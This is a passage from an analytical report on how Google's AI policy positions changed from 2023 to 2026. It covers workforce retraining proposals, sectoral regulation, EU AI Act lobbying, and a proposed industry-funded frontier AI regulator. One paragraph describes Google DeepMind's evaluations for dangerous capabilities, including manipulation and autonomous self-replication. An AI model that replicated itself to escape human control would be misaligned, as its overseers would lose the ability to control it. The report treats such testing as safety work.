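The institute's more recent work focuses more on people who have to change jobs. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (range 6 to 16 million) may need to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. These are also projections, but they suggest the 2023 figure is an incomplete guide to what workers need.

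### What became of the proposals

The Opportunity Agenda proposed a global AI corps to give people experience of using AI on the job. It also proposed an AI adjustment assistance programme to offer retraining to workers affected by AI, especially lower-paid and rural ones. The programme was modelled on trade adjustment assistance, the US scheme for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, though Google said that scheme had been insufficient. The agenda also called for apprenticeships, certificates that several industries would recognise, training for new researchers within about 18 months, and easier immigration for AI experts.

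Google also had an interest in some of these proposals, because it recruits AI experts from abroad and runs its own certificate courses. It reports that 75% of graduates had a positive outcome within six months, such as a new job or a raise. That figure relies on graduates' own reports and has no comparison group of similar people who did not take a course. The argument for public benefit is that scarce experts would strengthen a country's research and that short courses are cheaper than degrees.

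Google did not pursue all of its 2023 proposals for long. Its later page *Unlocking AI's potential in North America* adapts several of them to the United States, but its June 2026 paper on AI governance omits most of them.

| Proposal in 2023 | Later US page | June 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Global Resource for AI Research | Strengthen the US National AI Research Resource | Absent |
| Copyright exception for training | Kept, "while respecting legitimate rights" | Kept as fair use, with an opt-out for website owners |
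| Cross-border data flows | Kept | Absent |
| Global AI corps | American AI Corps | Absent, but short placements for technical experts |
| AI adjustment assistance | Absent | Stronger unemployment insurance, if unemployment rises |
| Immigration for AI experts | Absent | Absent |

Google called the research resource a proposal in November 2023. The resource had made some progress by the time of the later page, where Google wanted to strengthen it and asked Congress to pass the CREATE Act, which would give it a permanent legal basis. By June 2026, Google's infrastructure chapter was about electricity. In it, Google asked for faster permits for the power plants and transmission lines that data centres need, and did not mention public computing for researchers. On copyright, Google restored the control for publishers that it had left out in November 2023, and said it was paying for some specialised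 content that is not public.

RAISE US, a private non-profit founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, has taken up part of the work agenda. It began in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training. It works mainly with states and large employers, not the federal government (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). Google joined its funders in October, when total commitments passed $735 million (Allen, 2026, *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce*). Raimondo told Allen that federal action was not keeping pace with Americans' anxiety about AI.

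### Google's work proposals in 2026

In June 2026, Google treated AI's effect on jobs as uncertain and recommended gathering better information first. It promised to share data on how people use its AI tools and to help improve the country's fragmented labour statistics. There is a good case for this, since official data can struggle to capture jobs that arise from new technologies, as Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out. Google's data would be useful, but they would cover only its own customers, and outside researchers would need enough access to check Google's conclusions.

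Google's main training proposal was public support for "earn-and-learn" schemes, in which people are paid while they train with an employer. Companies tend to provide too little broadly useful training because rivals may hire away the workers they train. A subsidy can correct this, but people usually need a job, or at least an apprenticeship, to benefit.

Google said the federal government might need to strengthen unemployment insurance, make benefits portable between jobs and broaden wage insurance "if and when" evidence showed rising unemployment from AI. Wage insurance pays part of the difference in wages when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. In 2023 Google had recommended adjustment assistance without such a condition.

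The condition might never be met, even if AI reduced the number of office jobs. In November 2026 the US unemployment rate fell to 4.03%, its lowest since January 2025 (Berger, 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*). Yet that same month, the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US reported that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend predicted. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, quote their explanation: "They're not being hired in the first place."

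The unemployment rate can miss this because it counts only people who have no job and are looking for one. A graduate who wanted an office job but took work in a café counts as employed, and one who returned to university or stopped looking is not counted at all.

It is far from certain that AI caused the gap. The researchers extended the 2005–19 trend to get an expected 33.4 million white-collar jobs, against about 31.9 million actual ones, so attributing the gap to AI depends on whether that growth would otherwise have continued. They also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. These may well explain the start of the decline, because white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, when few companies had made much use of generative AI.

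Entry-level job postings are more suggestive evidence. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but barely changed in the broader economy. By contrast, Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services led job openings in October. However, hiring rates held steady that month, so more postings had not yet led to more hiring.

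### Would the aid reach people who were never hired?

Most of this support would not help new graduates who cannot find a first job. Wage insurance needs a previous wage to compare with the new one, and US unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings. An adjustment programme modelled on trade assistance would be for people who had lost a job. New graduates have not lost one, and they could not prove that AI was the reason employers rejected them.

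Displaced workers still need such programmes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* implies that more than a third were not. Ramírez and colleagues expect most of the decline in employment to be in lower-paid work such as office support, retail and transport, where people have jobs to lose. Help for these workers does not necessarily cover people at the start of their careers.

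The Opportunity Agenda came close to identifying this problem in 2023. Google warned that skills might atrophy as AI took over the routine tasks novices used to learn from, but left this for further study. Of its proposals, the AI corps and the apprenticeships would be the most useful to people without experience, if they were open to the unemployed. RAISE US also plans to expand apprenticeships and early-career training.

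Apprenticeships depend on employers creating places, though, and an employer that has stopped hiring juniors may not want apprentices either. A subsidy for each additional junior hire would address the shortage more directly than one for training existing staff, although some employers would claim it for people they meant to hire anyway. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, education and public services. That would cost more than anything Google proposed, but people could apply without having lost a job first.

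## How Google used these positions in legislative debates, 2023 to 2026

### The hub-and-spoke model

In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president, asked how the country should hold AI companies to account. Google replied in June by proposing a "hub-and-spoke" version of sectoral regulation, in which a central body such as NIST would advise the sectoral regulators, who would keep the power to make and enforce rules. According to Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI’s calls for government A.I. czar*, Google preferred this to a "Department of AI", arguing that banking and health care raise different problems and that the regulators in each sector understand its problems better.

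The model improves on the Recommendations, which offered little help with problems that occur in every field. For example, NIST could develop one method for testing a system for bias, and the regulators of banks, insurers and employers could each apply it.

OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a new agency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told Congress in May that such an agency should license the developers of advanced AI. Anthropic took a middle position, wanting developers to report large training runs to regulators and submit their systems to adversarial testing before release, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, And Anthropic Respond To NTIA’s Call For Accountability*. Google was less opposed to licensing than its filing suggested. Walker told the *Washington Post* that he was "not opposed" to a new regulator that would license large language models, though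 he thought NIST was well placed to lead.

The Washington Examiner's *A 'Department of AI'?* objects that NIST has no power to enforce rules and would need Congress to grant it. Google could reply that enforcement is the sectoral regulators' job. That works for a credit model, because banking supervisors already have the necessary powers, but not for a general-purpose model, which has no obvious sectoral regulator. A licensing agency would cover general-purpose models, but it could also protect established companies and discourage open-source developers.

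Sectoral regulation can be strict. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, agreed with Google that existing agencies should keep their jurisdiction, but wanted AI systems to pass some form of certification before deployment.

In March 2024, NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) recommended sectoral rules supported by a central capacity, and cited Google DeepMind's comment on the hub-and-spoke model. It left open whether that capacity should sit in an existing agency or a new one, and suggested that it might keep registers of high-risk systems, incidents and audits. The report also wanted agencies to require independent evaluations of some high-risk models and systems, and it held both developers and deployers responsible. The report, which was only advisory, therefore gave some support to Google's proposed structure, but not to leaving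 developers with few duties.

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

Google had already lost its main argument in Europe in 2021, when the European Commission proposed a law covering AI across sectors despite Google's request to extend existing review procedures instead. The draft focused on applications, so the next dispute was over general-purpose models, which have no single application.

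In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of foundation models, large models that other companies can adapt to many uses. Developers would have to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

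Google sent its objections to EU governments that September. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained them through a freedom of information request in Sweden. According to the group's *Byte by byte* (2023), Google wanted the law to cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses". A developer would therefore have had no such duties for a leading model that customers used to answer questions about deliveries, or for a weaker model that they used to screen job applicants. Google also called the copyright disclosure "unnecessary and difficult to implement".

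Google had good access to the people negotiating the law. Corporate Europe Observatory counted ten meetings on AI in 2023 between Google and European Commissioners or their staff, compared with twelve for all civil society organisations together. The effect of this access on the outcome is harder to show, because the French government and 150 European companies also wanted lighter rules, for reasons of their own. In February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* credited lobbying with persuading the Parliament and the EU's governments to postpone the question of general-purpose AI. Any such success was brief, because the Parliament proposed duties for general-purpose AI four months later.

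The final Act gives duties to developers of general-purpose models, whether or not customers use the models for high-risk purposes. Emirates 24/7's *Google to sign EU's AI code of practice despite concerns* reports that these developers must publish summaries of their training content and comply with EU copyright law. They must also provide documentation to companies that build on their models, and developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. Google had opposed both regulating developers regardless of how their models are used and requiring them to disclose training content, but the final Act does both.

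These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission could begin enforcing them a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. The code, written by 13 independent experts, is a voluntary guide to meeting the duties. Companies that sign it have a simpler way to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025).

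Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* says Google at first cast doubt on whether it would sign the EU AI Code of Practice, and argues that large technology companies weakened the code while experts were drafting it. On 30 July 2025, Google announced in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that it would sign. It said the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the early drafts, and thanked the drafters for the chance to comment. This suggests that the code moved in Google's direction, but not that Google's comments caused the change.

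Google still complained of departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign (Kroet, 2025). Google's signature was a limited concession, because the Act's duties applied to the company whether or not it signed.

### Google DeepMind and the UK summit

In October 2023, a month after Google's paper to EU governments, its laboratory Google DeepMind described a very different way to manage risk. The UK government had asked leading developers about their safety practices before its AI Safety Summit in November. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) sets out a procedure the laboratory was considering for future frontier models, which it expected to be far more capable than existing ones.

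Staff would give each model a risk category before training, based on how similar models had performed, with a margin for error. During training, they would check that the model did not significantly exceed its predicted performance. They would then apply the safeguards for its category, such as stricter information security, and only a committee of experts could relax them. The laboratory was also developing tests for dangerous abilities in biosecurity, cybersecurity, manipulation and autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help).

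All of this could happen before any customer had access to the model. Google DeepMind evidently thought a developer could assess some dangers without knowing what its customers would do, a possibility the brickmaker argument leaves out. The two positions are compatible if the law covers particular uses and developers voluntarily deal with the dangers of the model itself. The public would then depend on each developer's restraint, and at Google DeepMind a council of its own senior leaders recommended whether a model should go ahead.

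Google DeepMind supported government efforts to develop outside assurance and certification. The summit ended with a declaration that put no binding duties on developers.

### From the seven principles to the AI Action Plan

By June 2024, the US Congress and many states were considering AI bills. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, Walker (2024) endorsed five federal bills that a bipartisan group of senators had highlighted. Most of his principles repeated Google's earlier positions: regulate outputs, fill gaps in existing law, strengthen existing agencies and adopt the hub-and-spoke model. He also wanted national rules because the states alone had produced more than 600 bills.

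Walker argued that a general-purpose technology needs no regulator of its own, just as there is no "Department of Engines". However, US aviation regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, because a faulty engine is dangerous in any aircraft. The same reasoning would support testing a general-purpose model before companies build products on it.

Walker mentioned California's legislators only in passing and did not name SB 1047, the state's most contested AI bill that summer. The bill would have required developers of very large models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over serious harm. It conflicted with at least two of his principles because it was a state bill and it regulated models instead of outputs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Google had made much the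 same argument in Europe, but this does not show that Google influenced the veto.

Google took a harder line in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google said policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI, a change of emphasis from the May 2023 Policy Agenda. Google now asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, and to intervene in particular applications only where "demonstrably necessary".

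OpenAI, which had disagreed with Google about a licensing agency in 2023, also asked for relief from state rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google submits AI policy suggestions to the White House* (2025). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. The moratorium was broader than Google's request, which focused on frontier models.

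The submission was more moderate on the division of duties. Google said that whoever has most control over a step should be responsible for it, and that developers should give deployers the documentation they need to comply with the law, for example on how a model was trained. This goes further than the Recommendations. But Google also said developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers. That is fair when the misuse is hard to foresee, but much less fair when a developer knows its model gives usable instructions for making a weapon and could prevent this with little effort.

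Google also proposed that each developer's home government test the developer's models for national security risks, and that other countries accept the results. This would avoid duplicate tests, though the other countries would have to trust a government with an interest in its own companies' exports.

By June 2026, Google was saying it had supported state legislation requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is a law of this kind, but Google did not name the laws it had supported or say when. Google could support such laws and still want federal rules to replace them, especially if the federal rules were similar.

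### The proposal for a frontier regulator

In the same paper, Google proposed a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO), a private, industry-funded body that would set and enforce safety standards for frontier models under the supervision of a federal agency. Google suggested the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department as the supervisor. One precedent is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Google noted that in such arrangements the government agency has the final veto.

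The board would consist of independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions Google did not specify. A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. The provisional threshold would be 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used in training. Performing that many would take about 116 days on 10,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

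Google called this measure insufficient because it can include harmless models and miss dangerous ones. For example, a more efficient training method might produce the same dangerous ability with a tenth of the arithmetic. NIST or the FARO would therefore replace the number with a test of what a model can do, such as help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.

Each member would publish a framework that sets out its risk thresholds, safeguards, security practices and plans for serious incidents. Before releasing a materially new model, the company would attest to the FARO that it had followed the framework. Once a year, an independent auditor hired by the company would check whether it had followed the framework. This applies the process audit in the Recommendations to frontier developers. The auditor would review a standard set of documents, and the company could respond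 to the findings before the report was finalized and sent to the FARO in confidence.

The audit would initially check a company only against its own framework, so a company with lax thresholds could pass. The audit would also be annual, and a developer may release several models in a year, so a new model could be in use for months before an auditor looked at the decisions behind it. Google presented this arrangement as temporary and said the FARO could require audits of the models themselves once it had adopted technical standards. Google gave no timetable and did not say whether the FARO could stop a release.

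Google wanted the government to regulate AI below the frontier through existing law, amended where necessary. It made some exceptions, asking for federal rules on chatbots used by children, including a ban on game-like rewards and a procedure for questions about self-harm. It also wanted the government to require generative AI services to mark their output with watermarks or similar data.

| Question | Google in 2023 | Google in June 2026 |
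|---|---|---|
| Who oversees frontier models? | Existing agencies, with advice from NIST | The FARO, under a federal agency |
| What triggers the rules? | Mainly the intended use; governments should "consider" thresholds for models | 10^26 operations, then a test of capabilities |
| Who has the main duties? | Deployers in the Recommendations; documentation for high-risk systems in May | Developers, for frontier models |
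| What do auditors check? | The company's procedures | The company's procedures, and possibly the models later |
| What governs ordinary uses? | Existing law first, with extra duties for high-risk systems | Existing law, with new rules for children and watermarks |
| How do countries cooperate? | Shared technical standards | Shared standards and mutual recognition of approved models |

The largest change is that Google now accepts rules for a model itself, regardless of how customers use it. Google resisted such rules in Brussels in 2023, although it had mentioned thresholds in its May paper that year and Walker had not ruled out a licensing body. It still prefers process audits, and existing law for ordinary cases. It has also avoided a Department of AI, since the FARO would be private.

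### Would the FARO be independent?

The case for the FARO rests mainly on expertise. Few government agencies can match AI companies' salaries, but the FARO could pay market rates and hire people with security clearances. There is also a competitive problem, since a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Binding rules would help with this problem, which voluntary commitments cannot solve.

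In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Gondwe (2026) accepts that regulators need expertise but doubts that the FARO would be independent. The companies it regulates would fund it, supply much of its knowledge and sit on its board. Google also wants the board to weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race", which could make it harder to justify delaying a model when the evidence is incomplete. Gondwe recommends a board with a public-interest majority, funding required by law, public summaries of audits and limits on staff moving between the FARO and the companies.

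These changes would preserve most of the advantages that Google claims for its design, and one of Google's precedents already includes a version of the first change. The SEC appoints all five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of public companies, and only two may be accountants. Another precedent, the American Medical Association, is a poor fit because doctors don't have to join it and state boards issue their licences.

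Gondwe also objects to how Google divides harms between the FARO and existing law. The FARO would deal with cyberattacks and biological weapons, while existing law usually requires a specific act, an injured person and someone responsible, which some harms lack. For example, a local newspaper may lose readers and advertising to a chatbot that summarises its reporting without clearly copying any one article. This is a good argument for reforming competition or copyright law, but a weaker one against the FARO, whose specialists in weapons and computer security could do little about this kind of harm.

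His argument about other countries is more persuasive. Google hopes foreign governments will accept models the FARO has approved, but a body concerned with American security might never test how a model performs in Swahili, or in a clinic with no specialist. A government could accept the FARO's findings on weapons and still do its own checks on everything else.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In the comments alone, it found little sign of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as those from businesses.

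The study doesn't examine Google separately, and it counts citations without measuring their effect on the final rules. The researchers note that companies have a large advantage in lobbying, congressional testimony and the media, but a public consultation at least allows a university to submit contrary evidence. Under Google's plan, the audit reports would be confidential, so outside researchers could not check them for mistakes. Gondwe proposes public summaries, which those researchers could check if the summaries described the tests in enough detail.
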